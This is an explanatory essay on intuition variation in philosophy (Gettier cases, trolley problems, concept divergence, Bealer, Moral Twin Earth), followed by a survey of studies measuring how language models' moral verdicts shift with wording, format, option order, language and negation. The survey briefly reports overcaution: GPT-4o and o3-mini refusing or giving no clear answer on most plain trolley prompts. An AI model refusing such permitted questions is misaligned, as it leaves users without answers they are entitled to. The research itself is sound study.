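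Suppose one group uses "know" for any justified true belief, and the other only for a justified true belief that is not true by luck. In the car case, Bob's belief that Jill drives an American car is justified but true only by luck.

| Group | Answer | What the answer asserts | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | "Bob knows" | Bob has a justified true belief | Yes |
| Second | "Bob doesn't know" | Bob does not have a justified true belief that is free of luck | Yes |

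The two assertions are compatible, and each group would accept the other's answer if it learned what the other meant. The groups would also judge nearly every ordinary case the same way, so they could talk for years about who knows what without noticing that their concepts differ.

Frank Jackson took a similar line before anyone ran these experiments. In his 1998 book *From Metaphysics to Ethics*, he mentions meeting people who resisted Gettier's cases. Some seemed confused, but others, in his view, used the word "knowledge" to cover different cases. He thought it misguided to accuse this second group of error unless they claimed that their concept of knowledge was the same as everyone else's. His later paper *On Gettier holdouts* argues that there is no single answer to how philosophers should react to evidence that many people count Gettier cases as knowledge.

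Jackson's reply fits his view of what Gettier discovered. According to Schwarz's *Discoveries merely about concepts*, Jackson thinks Gettier showed that our concept of knowledge differs from our concept of justified true belief. Timothy Williamson thinks Gettier showed something about knowledge itself, and that a discovery merely about our concepts "would show little of philosophical interest". If Jackson is right, people with a different concept don't threaten Gettier's result, because the result is only about our concept.

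Sosa cannot give quite the same reply, because he insists that philosophers use intuitions to study rightness and justification themselves, not just our concepts of them. His version requires that there be two real statuses that a belief can have, and that each group's intuitions be evidence about one of them.

### Which kinds of variation the reply fits

The reply works best for the Gödel case, because how a name refers depends on the people who use it. The car case leaves little to explain, since later studies found no difference between the groups.

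Even when people from different cultures really do judge a case differently, they may share the concept involved, as the finding about High Chiefs in Samoa and Vanuatu suggests. For example, a doctor and an astrologer can share the concept of illness and disagree completely about who is about to fall ill.

Disagreement within a group is harder to explain. Even on the clearer question, about a third of the French participants said that Paul knew his wife was in hospital. To count everyone as right, a defender would have to say that people who grew up speaking the same language mean different things by one of its most common verbs. This is possible, because Gettier cases rarely come up in conversation, but it undermines what Sytsma and colleagues call the generalization assumption, that philosophers can discover what an ordinary concept is by consulting their own intuitions and generalizing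 from them. If concepts vary between neighbours, a philosopher may be right about his own concept of knowledge and not know how many people share it. Jackson can accept this more easily than most, because he already regarded people's intuitions as an empirical matter, though he thought asking a few students would usually be enough.

The reply does not explain order effects well, as Horvath pointed out. Researchers randomly assign people to read the cases in one of two orders, so reading the footbridge case would have to give some of them a new concept of wrongness within a minute or two.

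Some words do shift their meaning this quickly. A man of average height may count as tall in a conversation about jockeys but not in one about basketball players, and someone who says both things has not changed their mind. Contextualists about knowledge think that the standard for "know" also varies with the conversation. Sosa allowed that the word's meaning might be "at least contextually divergent". A contextualist could therefore say that people who have just read about a well-informed chemistry professor hold Charles to a stricter standard, and so do not contradict people who read about Charles first.

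This defence does not work well for the trolley cases. Many people who reject the push then give the switch the same rating. They seem to be trying to treat like cases alike, which makes sense only if they take "wrong" to mean the same thing both times. It is also hard to find a disputed concept in the disease problem, because participants only have to choose a program, and both groups understand "saved" and "die" in the ordinary way.

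### Two senses in one person

If Knobe is right that many people have conflicting intuitions about a single case, the conflict might come from two senses of one word. Bealer discusses an example in his 2004 paper. Many philosophers find it true both that water could have turned out not to be H2O and that water could not have been anything but H2O. Bealer argues that these claims do not conflict, because the first "could" concerns what people with the same evidence as ours might have discovered, while the second concerns what is possible for water itself.

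Bealer's test is to replace "could" with a word that has only one of these senses. A truth is contingent if it might have been false, and he finds that "contingent" is never used for what the evidence leaves open. When the philosophers he has in mind ask themselves whether it is contingent that water is H2O, they have no inclination to say yes, so the conflict disappears.

We can try the same test on Knobe's example of the woman who sings almost inaudibly after midnight. A researcher could ask whether she did what the rule's words forbid, and then whether she did what the rule was meant to prevent, instead of asking whether she violated it. Nearly everyone would presumably say yes to the first and no to the second, without feeling torn. That would support the two-sense reading, as does the finding that people tend to think such a person broke the rule only "in a narrow sense". But a judge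 would still have to decide whether to fine her, and could still feel torn about that.

In moral cases, distinguishing senses removes even less of the conflict. Someone torn about the footbridge case can agree that there is a reason to push the man and a reason not to, and still be unsure which reason is stronger. No ambiguity in "wrong" explains that uncertainty. Linguists also test for ambiguity by using a word once where two meanings may be needed. "The bank was muddy and charged high interest" sounds like a joke because "bank" needs a different meaning in each half, but "Pushing him was wrong, and so was lying about it afterwards" sounds normal.

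Even where the two-sense reading works, it doesn't support the reply that one group has a concept another group lacks, since every speaker has both senses.

### What evidence would show that concepts differ

Ichikawa objects that Sosa has described only a possibility. If someone says "There is a bank nearby", we can normally report that they said there is a bank nearby. The report would be wrong if they meant the side of a river and we meant a place that lends money. So if some students mean something other than knowledge by "know", we would be wrong to report that they thought Bob knew. We would also be wrong, when one of them asks a classmate "Do you know what time it is?", to report that she asked whether the classmate knew the time, and Ichikawa finds this hard to believe.

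His objection is strong against a large difference in meaning but weaker against a small one. If two concepts differ only in how they apply to Gettier cases, the report about the classmate would be inaccurate in a way that almost never matters. A defender still needs some positive reason to think the concepts differ.

Stich asked how Sosa could tell that the concepts differ without a theory of what makes two concepts the same, which is itself fiercely disputed. On Jerry Fodor's theory, for example, the fact that one person pays more attention than another to communal factors when deciding what to call knowledge is no reason to think that their concepts have different contents. Sosa answered that people can recognize a verbal dispute without any such theory. He cited a story by William James, in which a man circles a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving to stay on the far side.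 James's friends argued about whether the man goes round the squirrel. James pointed out that he does if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it.

Ichikawa agrees that James needed no theory, but argues that the campers did disagree. They were all speaking ordinary English, and some accepted that the man goes round the squirrel while others rejected it. So even when an argument is pointless and ends as soon as someone draws a distinction, the two sides may have been using the same concepts.

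In *Verbal Disputes*, David Chalmers looks for general tools for telling when a dispute is verbal. One is to ban the disputed word and see whether the two sides still disagree about anything. In Bob's case, a researcher could ask both groups whether his belief is justified, whether it is true, whether it is true by luck, and whether he should check before betting money on it. If the groups agreed about all of this and differed only over "know", their dispute would be verbal.

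This test alone cannot show that the concepts differ. Burge's patient and his doctor might agree about the condition of his thigh and differ only over whether to call it arthritis. Yet the patient accepts the correction when the doctor tells him that arthritis affects only joints, which shows that he was mistaken about the doctor's concept rather than correct about one of his own. So a researcher should also check how people respond to correction. Someone who says "Then I was wrong about Bob" probably shares the usual concept, while someone who says "That isn't what I mean by knowing" may not. This would fit Jackson's exception for people who claim that their concept is everyone else's.

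Without evidence of this kind, the reply that people who disagree are using different concepts can make people reliable by definition. Alvin Goldman holds that possessing a concept tends to give people intuitions that match its content. If every lasting difference in intuition counted as a difference in concept, nobody could have lasting false intuitions about what their own concept covers. People would be reliable only in the sense that each had described their own habits correctly.

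### Stich's question about whose concept matters

Suppose the evidence showed that two groups had different concepts of knowledge. Stich grants that this would be no problem for philosophers who only want to describe concepts, since they would have discovered a second one to describe. But many philosophers also want to use the concept, for instance in a theory of how people ought to revise their beliefs. They would have to explain why the theory should use their concept instead of the other group's.

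Stich raised a related objection in the 1990s. If we had grown up in another culture, we might have had other intuitions and so valued a different status for our beliefs. He thought it arbitrary, even xenophobic, to prefer the status that we happen to value. Sosa answered that we can value both statuses. Knowledge is good to have, and so is justified true belief, so people who prize one need not quarrel with people who prize the other. Ichikawa thinks this answer is wholly correct.

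It seems correct as long as the question is only what is worth having. But people also write "know" into rules. Suppose a juror may convict only if she knows the defendant is guilty. Her belief in his guilt is justified and true, but true by luck. She may convict under one concept of knowledge but must acquit under the other, and the fact that each status is valuable will not help her choose. Anyone who uses the concept to guide what people do therefore has to answer Stich's question.

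### Moral Twin Earth

Moral concepts need separate treatment because they usually guide action. In the early 1990s, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons developed a thought experiment, Moral Twin Earth, which suggests that people can genuinely disagree about morality even if they use moral words very differently.

Their target was a theory defended by the philosopher Richard Boyd, a moral realist, who thinks there are moral facts that do not depend on what anyone believes. On his theory, the word "good" refers to whatever natural property causally regulates people's use of it, much as "water" refers to the stuff that fills our rivers and glasses. Horgan and Timmons ask us to imagine that on Earth this property is roughly that of producing the best consequences. On Moral Twin Earth, the property that regulates the use of moral words has to do instead with keeping certain duties whatever the consequences.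 The people there are otherwise much like us, though they feel guilt more readily and sympathy less readily. They use "right" and "wrong" as we do when they deliberate, criticize each other and decide what to do.

On Boyd's theory, the moral words of the two planets refer to different properties. If an Earthling said that flipping the switch is right and a visitor from Moral Twin Earth said it is wrong, they could both be speaking the truth. Horgan and Timmons think we clearly would not see it that way. Travellers who learned that the liquid called "water" on the other planet had a different composition would conclude that the two planets use the word for different things and stop arguing, but in the case of "right" they would conclude that they disagree about which acts are right and keep arguing.

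If so, people share a moral concept largely because it plays the same part for them in deciding how to live, and it can play that part even when their verdicts differ. American and Chinese participants who disagree about flipping the switch are then probably answering the same question.

A moral realist could still insist that the words differ in meaning, but would then have to accept some unwelcome consequences. Suppose that "wrong" in one language refers to one property and its usual translation refers to another. There might then be objective facts about both properties, but neither set of facts would settle whether the man at the switch should flip it. He must either flip it or not, and each community could tell him only what is wrong in its own sense. Moral criticism between cultures would also mostly fail to address the views it criticizes. A campaigner who told a slaveholding society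 that slavery is wrong would be changing the subject. These consequences are much less of a problem for someone who thinks that moral judgments express attitudes, or that moral truth is relative to a culture.

There are two good objections to the thought experiment. Horgan and Timmons rely on an intuition about an imaginary case, which is the method in dispute. Janice Dowell adds that speaking English well does not make anyone an authority on what words mean in a language no one has ever spoken. It may also be possible to disagree without sharing a concept. Two friends who want to eat at different restaurants are in conflict even if neither has said anything false, and the sense that Earthlings and their twins disagree might come from a similar practical conflict. That would preserve the claim that both can speak truly, but a realist wants moral arguments to be about what is true, not just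 about what to do.

Bealer's own theory doesn't settle whether people on the two planets use the same concepts. He counts "good" and "ought" as semantically stable, but stability guarantees a shared meaning only between communities in qualitatively the same epistemic situation. The two communities differ in their feelings and in how they apply the words, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

### Moral truths that competent people cannot deny

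In *The Moral Fixed Points* (2014), Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau argue that there are limits to how far people can disagree about morality and still be fully competent with moral concepts. They hold that some substantive moral claims are conceptual truths, such as the claim that, other things being equal, it is wrong to slaughter people for fun. They argue that a set of rules without such claims would not be a morality for beings like us, and that a person who denies such a claim shows a conceptual deficiency.

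For Horgan and Timmons, sharing a moral concept depends mainly on what moral words are used for, whereas Cuneo and Shafer-Landau also require some agreement about what the words apply to. The two views do not have to conflict. People on both planets could accept that it is wrong to kill for fun and still disagree about the switch. But Cuneo and Shafer-Landau's claim would then help little with the experimental findings. Whether to flip the switch is not one of their fixed points, and hardly anyone expected surveys to find widespread approval of killing for fun. Their account would make people reliable about the easy cases, but it would not show whether they are reliable about the cases on which their intuitions vary.

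The charge of deficiency is also hard to sustain against some people who deny the fixed points. The philosopher J. L. Mackie held that all claims that an act is wrong are false, because nothing has the authority that such claims imply. He reached this view by argument, and he seems to have understood moral concepts as well as his critics did. Williamson makes a similar point about the logician Vann McGee, who published a supposed counterexample to modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer "Q" from "P" and "if P then Q". Even if McGee was mistaken, it is implausible that he didn't understand "if". An expert can reject nearly any principle for theoretical reasons and still understand the words in it.

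### Bealer's local misunderstanding

Bealer's account of error allows for mistakes by competent people. Besides outright misunderstanding, such as that of Burge's patient, he describes *local* misunderstanding, a temporary lapse in someone who otherwise understands the concept fully. He compares it to a cold. A doctor may give someone with a cold a clean bill of health because the body will get rid of it without help.

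Bealer's example comes from one of his own classes. A student reported an intuition that −3 is a prime number. But it also seemed to him that a prime can be divided only by itself and one, and he noticed that −3 is the product of −3 and 1 and also of 3 and −1. He concluded that negative numbers cannot be prime. He then noticed that 3 is also the product of −1 and −3, and concluded, without being told, that the definition must be restricted to the natural numbers. Bealer infers that the student had understood the concept all along and had used some of his intuitions to correct another.

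Bealer explains a disagreement between Hilary Putnam and Rudolf Carnap in the same way. Suppose it seems to Putnam that the liquid on twin earth is not water, and seems to Carnap that it is. It would be absurd to say that either of them misunderstands the everyday concept of water. Bealer thinks that Carnap's theoretical beliefs have temporarily disrupted his understanding, and that he could recover by thinking about similar cases, such as whether he would still want to call stones on another planet diamonds if they looked like diamonds but were really cubic zirconia. Given enough time on his own, Bealer thinks, Carnap would come to agree with Putnam without learning any new facts about water.

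On this account, people who disagree share a concept, at least one of them is wrong about it, and argument can show which. This preserves real disagreement, so a moral realist can accept it without the problems of the concept-divergence reply. Bealer says that local misunderstanding is especially common in ethics. The account also fits order effects rather well, since reading about the footbridge case might cause this kind of temporary lapse. But it does not show which people have lapsed, since those who condemn flipping the switch after reading about the footbridge case may have lapsed or may have recovered from a lapse.

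In ring theory, −3 counts as prime in the integers because the definition ignores differences of sign. The student in the prime number example could therefore have kept his first intuition and revised the principle about divisors instead, and he would have ended up with a concept that mathematicians use. The way he corrected himself doesn't show whether his reasoning revealed the concept he had from the start or whether he had no definite concept of a prime negative number until he chose one.

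### Whether the diagnosis can be tested

Critics may suspect that Bealer can explain away any awkward judgment. He allows that an error may come from poor understanding, poor conditions for judging, or some other defect that nobody can yet foresee. When critics imagined someone who still lacked the right intuitions no matter how intelligent they became, Bealer asked what could explain this except a failure of understanding. He even suggests in *A Theory of Concepts and Concept Possession* that readers who disagree with his analysis may be thinking of something less than completely determinate possession of a concept.

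This is legitimate if Bealer is only defining full understanding, since no survey could refute a definition. But a theory that fits every possible pattern of answers gets no support from the pattern we find, so he cannot also use it as evidence that actual people judge well.

A particular diagnosis of local misunderstanding is different because it can be tested. If it is correct, people who share a concept but disagree about a case should come to agree as they consider more cases, without anyone teaching them new facts or telling them the answer. Researchers could take people who disagree about the switch and give them a long series of related cases over several weeks, varying the order at random. It would be good evidence for Bealer's diagnosis if most of them reached the same verdict regardless of their initial one, and good evidence against it if their final verdicts depended on the order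 of the cases.

The history of philosophy offers some encouragement. Bealer lists theories that philosophers abandoned because of counterexamples, such as the theory that being in pain is just being disposed to behave in certain ways. Most people concluded that this was false after considering imaginary Spartans who feel pain but have trained themselves never to show it. Gettier's cases had a similar effect on the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. In both examples, though, philosophers used intuitions about concrete cases to correct a general theory. It is less clear what should correct those intuitions when they change with the order of the cases.

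Philosophers have argued about the trolley cases for decades without settling them. Bealer can say that they need more time, since he warns that a local misunderstanding can be deeply hidden and that recovering from it can be long and hard. But without a time limit, a failure to agree can never count against him. A defender who wants the diagnosis of misunderstanding to be testable should therefore say in advance how much discussion should be enough.

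A defender also does not have to explain every contrary judgment. Ichikawa argues that philosophers are obliged to explain away intuitions less often than people sometimes suppose. If other sources provide strong evidence for a theory, it may be reasonable to call a conflicting judgment false and admit that nobody yet knows why people make it.

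## How far the moral verdicts of language models change with the prompt

Researchers have run similar tests on large language models, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude. A model answers a prompt, such as a description of a case followed by a question. Its answer is a case judgment, whether or not it expresses an intuition. Small edits to a story rarely change a model's moral verdict, but retelling the story, negating the question or changing the answer format can change it much more often, especially in hard cases.

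These shifts are easier to measure in models than in people. Researchers mostly compare separate groups of people, so they can only estimate how many would have switched. They can give the same model both versions of a case in separate conversations, with no memory carried over, and count the changed verdicts directly.

### Flip rates and the noise floor

The basic measure is the flip rate, the share of a model's verdicts that change when researchers alter the prompt. If a model judges 1,000 cases and 200 of its verdicts change after researchers reword the cases, the flip rate is 20%.

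Some of those verdicts would have changed without any rewording. A model assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce "yes" on one run and "no" on the next. The noise floor is the share of verdicts that change when researchers rerun the same prompt. If the noise floor is 8%, a flip rate of 8% after rewording is no evidence that wording matters, but a flip rate of 20% is.

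A noise floor covers only the randomness at the time it is measured, so it can miss changes in a model's answers over time. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) asked GPT-4o whether to pull the lever in the trolley problem. On 5 March 2026, 30% of its answers were yes. Nine days later, with the same prompt and model version, 14% were. OpenAI may have changed its safety filters or some other part of the system around the model. If Himmelreich had used one wording on the first date and another on the second, this drift could have been mistaken for a 16-point effect of wording.

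Many early studies of models' moral views used a single prompt format, so they could not detect whether the format affected the answers. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that the earlier findings did not hold.

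### Everyday dilemmas

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tests how much moral verdicts change when a conflict is retold. It uses 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole, where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each post in 11 ways. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewrites and judged that all 100 kept the core conflict. Four other models then decided whether the narrator, the other person, everyone or no one was at fault. Newer models have since superseded all four.

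| Model | Noise floor | Surface edits | Point of view | Explanation first | Instructions moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 21% | 39% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 13% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 27% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 30% | 21% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 22.8% | 22.5% |

The surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one, such as a remark about the weather. They flipped 7.5% of verdicts, which is below the noise floor of 8.3%, so van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat these flips as largely noise.

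But the two figures measure slightly different things. The flip rate is how often one new verdict differs from the most common verdict in three runs of the original post, while the noise floor is how often those three runs were not unanimous. Three runs have more chances to disagree than one. If each case has only two plausible verdicts, a single rerun would differ from the most common verdict between one third and two thirds as often as the three runs disagree, which puts the comparable floor at about 3% to 6%. Surface edits therefore probably had a small effect. For GPT-4.1, the flip rate exceeded even the higher three-run floor.

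Changing the point of view flipped 24.3% of verdicts, far above the floor on either measure. If the correct verdict is the same for the original and the rewrite, average accuracy across the two is at most about 88%. Rewriting the story in the third person flipped 27.3%, and rewriting it in the first person flipped 21.3%.

The first-person result is odd, because the original posts were already in the first person. The rewrite mainly removed the forum's jargon. For example, "AITA" ("Am I the asshole") became "Am I at fault". Someone can be slightly at fault without being an asshole, so some of these flips may be reasonable. van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that even careful rewrites can subtly change what a story suggests about people's intentions or how close they are to each other.

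The remaining rewrites added a hint about who was to blame, and flipped 10.8% of verdicts. In one post, a man questions his girlfriend's decision to drink Earl Grey, because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models found no one at fault. When the post ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of a question, three models blamed him. Across the whole set, adding a self-defense made the models slightly more likely, on average, to blame the narrator. Such a flip is not clearly an error, because a narrator's lack of self-doubt might be evidence of how he behaved.

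Flips were concentrated in ambiguous cases. Verdicts that blamed the other person flipped only 9% of the time. Verdicts that blamed no one flipped much more often, though the paper gives two different rates, 30% and 54%. A model that gave varying answers to the original post was also more likely to change its verdict when the post changed. Many of the flips were still serious, since 58% changed whether the narrator was to blame at all.

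### Answer formats and reasoning models

The same researchers also compared three structured answer formats on 100 of the original posts. In the standard format, the model gave its verdict and then explained it. In the second, it explained first. The third moved the instructions to the system prompt, a separate message that usually sets a chatbot's general behaviour. Any two of these formats produced different verdicts in about 22% to 28% of cases. GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model when the prompt stayed the same, but moving the instructions changed 39% of its verdicts.

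van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that format matters more than anything else they varied. The comparison is not quite fair, because they chose the posts for this test so that each of the four verdicts was equally common. In the full set, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other person, which is the most stable verdict. The smaller sample therefore contained more fragile cases, and some of the extra flips probably come from that.

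When the models received only the post, with no request for a verdict, the results differed from those in the structured formats 51% to 55% of the time. The share of responses blaming the narrator fell from 38% to 9%, and 21% gave no verdict. Part of this gap comes from classifying the responses, since another model had to infer a verdict from free-form advice. Two people who did the same task agreed only 66% of the time, though they agreed 89% of the time on the simpler question of whether the response blamed the narrator. When a change of format changed whether the narrator was blamed, it cleared the narrator about four times as often as it blamed them.

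Reasoning models, which generate a long chain of intermediate text before they answer, were not much steadier. The researchers tested o3-mini, Claude with extended thinking, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B, all now superseded, on 1,200 posts and rewrites that again overrepresented fragile cases. The models flipped 19.4% of their verdicts overall, from 17.2% for o3-mini to 22.9% for QwQ-32B, though some of these flips are bound to be noise.

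Verdicts were less stable when the reasoning included some check of the conclusion, as 46% of the reasoning texts did. When the models checked their conclusions in all three formats, their verdicts agreed across formats 38% of the time, compared with 76% when they checked in none. This does not show that checking makes verdicts less stable, since ambiguous cases probably lead to both more checking and more changes of verdict.

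### The order of the options and the averaging artifact

A model might change many individual verdicts and still have fairly steady moral priorities. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do large language models rank moral values?* by giving models pairs of one-sentence descriptions of wrongdoing and asking which was morally worse. Each description showed someone violating one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or avoiding physical harm.

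Seven principles make 21 pairs. The researchers used six sets of descriptions, from the most severe violations to the mildest, and presented each pair in both orders. The models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4.1 Fast, all without reasoning. OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, at least, have since released newer models. The researchers recorded the probability that each model assigned to "1" and to "2" as its first word, instead of collecting answers. The same prompt always gave the same probabilities, so there was no sampling noise.

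A model's choices fit a ranking only if they are transitive: if it picks A as worse than B, and B as worse than C, it must also pick A as worse than C. Across the five models, six sets and two orders, 36 of 60 groups of choices fit some ranking. The model gave every choice a probability of at least 90% in only 8 groups, 6 of which came from GPT-5.2. Wasson and colleagues also tested whether a model might be switching between several consistent rankings, but only 13 of the 60 groups fit that description.

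Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or changed how the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. This is a strict test, because a model fails it if even one of the 21 choices crosses 50% and alters the ranking. In 8 of the 30 comparisons, the choices formed a ranking in one order but not the other. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm went from the worst violation to the second least bad. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent model, with the same result in both orders for three of its six sets.

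Averaging hid these differences. When the researchers averaged each model's 12 probabilities for every pair of principles, four of the five models had a clear ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. These four rankings were nearly identical and resembled those of most people in an earlier study. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets.

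An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model compares three acts, and these are the probabilities that it picks the one named first as worse:

| Comparison | Original order | Reversed order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| B against C | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| A against C | 40% | 90% | 65% |

In the original order, the model judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, so its choices are circular. In the reversed order, it makes the opposite choice for each pair, which is also circular. The averages nevertheless form a consistent ranking, with A above B, B above C and A above C, that the model did not follow in either order.

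Averaging over both orders can still be useful because it cancels a tendency to pick whichever option comes first. But the average shows only which way a model leans overall, and a user who asks once sees the options in only one order.

### Rewordings that change the question

Some large shifts in a model's answers are not inconsistencies, because the new wording changes the question. Himmelreich tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and o3-mini, which newer models have superseded. GPT-4o answered yes 14% of the time when the prompt named the trolley problem and asked "Should I pull the lever?", and 99% of the time when it asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible.

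Most of that shift came from refusals and unclear answers changing to yes. With the original wording, 69% of GPT-4o's responses were refusals or gave no clear answer, probably because the request for advice triggered its safety training. Describing the case in full, while still asking "Should I", raised the share of yes answers to 100%. A study that counted every response other than yes as a moral objection would have greatly overstated how often the model objected.

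On the footbridge case, GPT-4o-mini almost never said that the user should push the person, but 92% of its answers said that pushing was permissible. Those answers are consistent if pushing is allowed but not required. The reasoning models' answers varied less on the lever case, but not on the footbridge case. When the prompt described the footbridge case instead of naming it, o3-mini's yes answers rose from 2% to 71%, and its refusals fell from 86% to zero.

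Changing the options can also change the question. In a healthcare dilemma from *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), models chose a third option 79% of the time when it was labelled "decide randomly" and 59% when it was labelled "decline to choose". Declining to choose is different from deciding randomly, and the labels "flip a coin" and "leave it to chance", which are closer in meaning to "decide randomly", had much smaller effects. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite picked the third option every time, whatever its label, while Llama 3.3 70B was the most sensitive to the label. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) reports that all 12 models tested chose compromises more often when the prompt told them to consider how to resolve the conflict.

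It helps to compare a slanted rewording with a neutral paraphrase as well as with a rerun. *Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did this with three small models that are now old: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. Slanted versions flipped an average of 28.6% of decisions across moral, medical, legal and social cases. On the moral dilemmas, descriptions that highlighted particular values flipped 33% to 43% of decisions, compared with 12% to 14% for neutral paraphrases. More vivid wording flipped only slightly more decisions than a paraphrase did.

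Hwang and colleagues slanted each version against the model's original choice, so we shouldn't expect ordinary rewording to produce the same 28.6% rate. They also count some doubtful pairs as factually equivalent. In one example, a post's "harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate", which a reader could reasonably take to describe a less harmful post.

### The same dilemma in different languages

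Translating a prompt changes its words but is meant to preserve its meaning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, cites work by Jin and colleagues showing that models' moral judgments depend on the language of the prompt and match people's judgments well in some languages and poorly in others.

A model that receives a dilemma in Chinese usually also reasons in Chinese, so comparing its verdicts in Chinese and English cannot separate the effect of the dilemma's language from the effect of the reasoning's language. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) varied the two separately for 13 models, for example by giving a model an English dilemma and telling it to explain its reasoning in Chinese. The language of the reasoning accounted for about twice as much of the variation in verdicts as the language of the dilemma. Much of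 the difference between languages therefore seems to arise while the model produces its answer, and not only from small changes of meaning in the translated case.

These differences are weak evidence about the people who speak the languages. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), which compares models' moral reasoning across languages, treats them as patterns in the models' behaviour and warns against concluding from them that a community has a fixed moral outlook.

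### "Should" and "should not"

Negation gives a more exact test than paraphrase or translation, because anyone who agrees that a person should do something ought to disagree that the person should not. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, tested 16 models on 14 dilemmas. In one, a repairman cannot afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. The models had to agree or disagree with one of four proposals:

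1. He should rob the store.
2. He should not rob the store.
3. He should save his daughter even if it means he must rob the store.
4. He should not save his daughter if it means he must rob the store.

Elkins and Chun count agreement with proposals 1 and 3, and disagreement with 2 and 4, as endorsing the robbery. Their Negation Sensitivity Index is the highest rate of endorsement across the four proposals minus the lowest. It is 0 if the wording makes no difference and 1 if a model always endorses the robbery under one wording and never does under another.

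For the four proposals in the order listed, the eight American commercial models together endorsed the robbery 40%, 98%, 44% and 0% of the time. If these figures came from a single model, its index for this dilemma would be 0.98 − 0 = 0.98. With only the plain "should" and "should not" proposals, it would be 0.98 − 0.40 = 0.58. The smaller figure is the better measure of sensitivity to negation, because the last two proposals also mention the daughter. Someone could reject proposal 4 because it sounds like abandoning her, without favouring robbery.

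Across all 14 dilemmas, the average rates of endorsement were:

| Proposal | Small open models | American commercial models | Chinese commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should do it | 24% | 25% | 37% |
| Should not do it | 77% | 34% | 21% |
| Should pursue the goal even if it means doing it | 31% | 32% | 39% |
| Should not pursue the goal if it means doing it | 100% | 57% | 44% |

The small models mostly disagreed with the proposal, whether it said that someone "should" do the act (24% agreement) or "should not" (23%). Disagreeing with "should not" was counted as endorsing the act, so the models seem to favour the act much more when the proposal forbids it (77% endorsement, against 24%).

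The small models, Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 3 4B, Granite 3.3 2B and Phi-4-mini, scored between 0.64 and 0.86 overall on the index. Most commercial models scored much lower. Among the commercial models, scores ranged from 0.18 for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash to 0.71 for Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4.1, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-4.6, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-8B fell in between. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek have all released newer models since.

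Reasoning reduced Grok 4.1's score from 0.47 to 0.20. This is a large improvement, but it comes from a single pair of models. Random variation also raises the index, since the highest of four noisy figures will usually exceed the lowest even if wording has no effect. After Elkins and Chun subtracted an estimate of this noise, Gemini 3 Flash's score fell from 0.18 to 0.07, while most other scores fell by 0.05 or less.

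A more serious correction came from human coders, who read 198 of the responses in full. Of the 102 that the index counted as endorsing the act, 39 (38%) did not endorse it, and the reasoning in 25 of those opposed it. The models had to agree or disagree before giving their reasons, and in 13% of the coded responses the reasons conflicted with the verdict. When the coders' results are weighted to represent all the responses, genuine support is 34% for "should" and 26% for "should not". The large rise in the raw figures for the small models therefore comes mostly from the answer format. Still, verdicts can flip in opposite directions without changing the average, and an answer that contradicts its own explanation is hardly reliable either.

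### Comparisons with people

Disagreeing with both a proposal and its opposite is an example of yes-no bias. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared this bias in models and people. According to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), the models were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, all since superseded.

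The first study gave 22 dilemmas to the models and to 285 people in a representative American sample. In the moral dilemmas, the models showed a stronger omission bias than people did, more often favouring doing nothing even when acting would help more people. A second study, with 474 people, reworded the dilemmas to separate doing nothing from saying no. Most of the models tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, so rewording it changed their advice. A third study, with 491 people, found both biases again in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit.

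404 Media reports that in the Reddit dilemmas, switching between asking about doing something and asking about not doing it changed people's answers by 4.6 percentage points and the four models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points. People were much steadier than the models under this change, but rewording the disease problem moves people's choices by more than 40 points.

The bias probably comes from the training that turns a model into a chatbot. Cheung and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1 and found strong biases in the chatbot version. Dolan reports that neither the original model nor a version trained on data from psychology experiments showed these biases.

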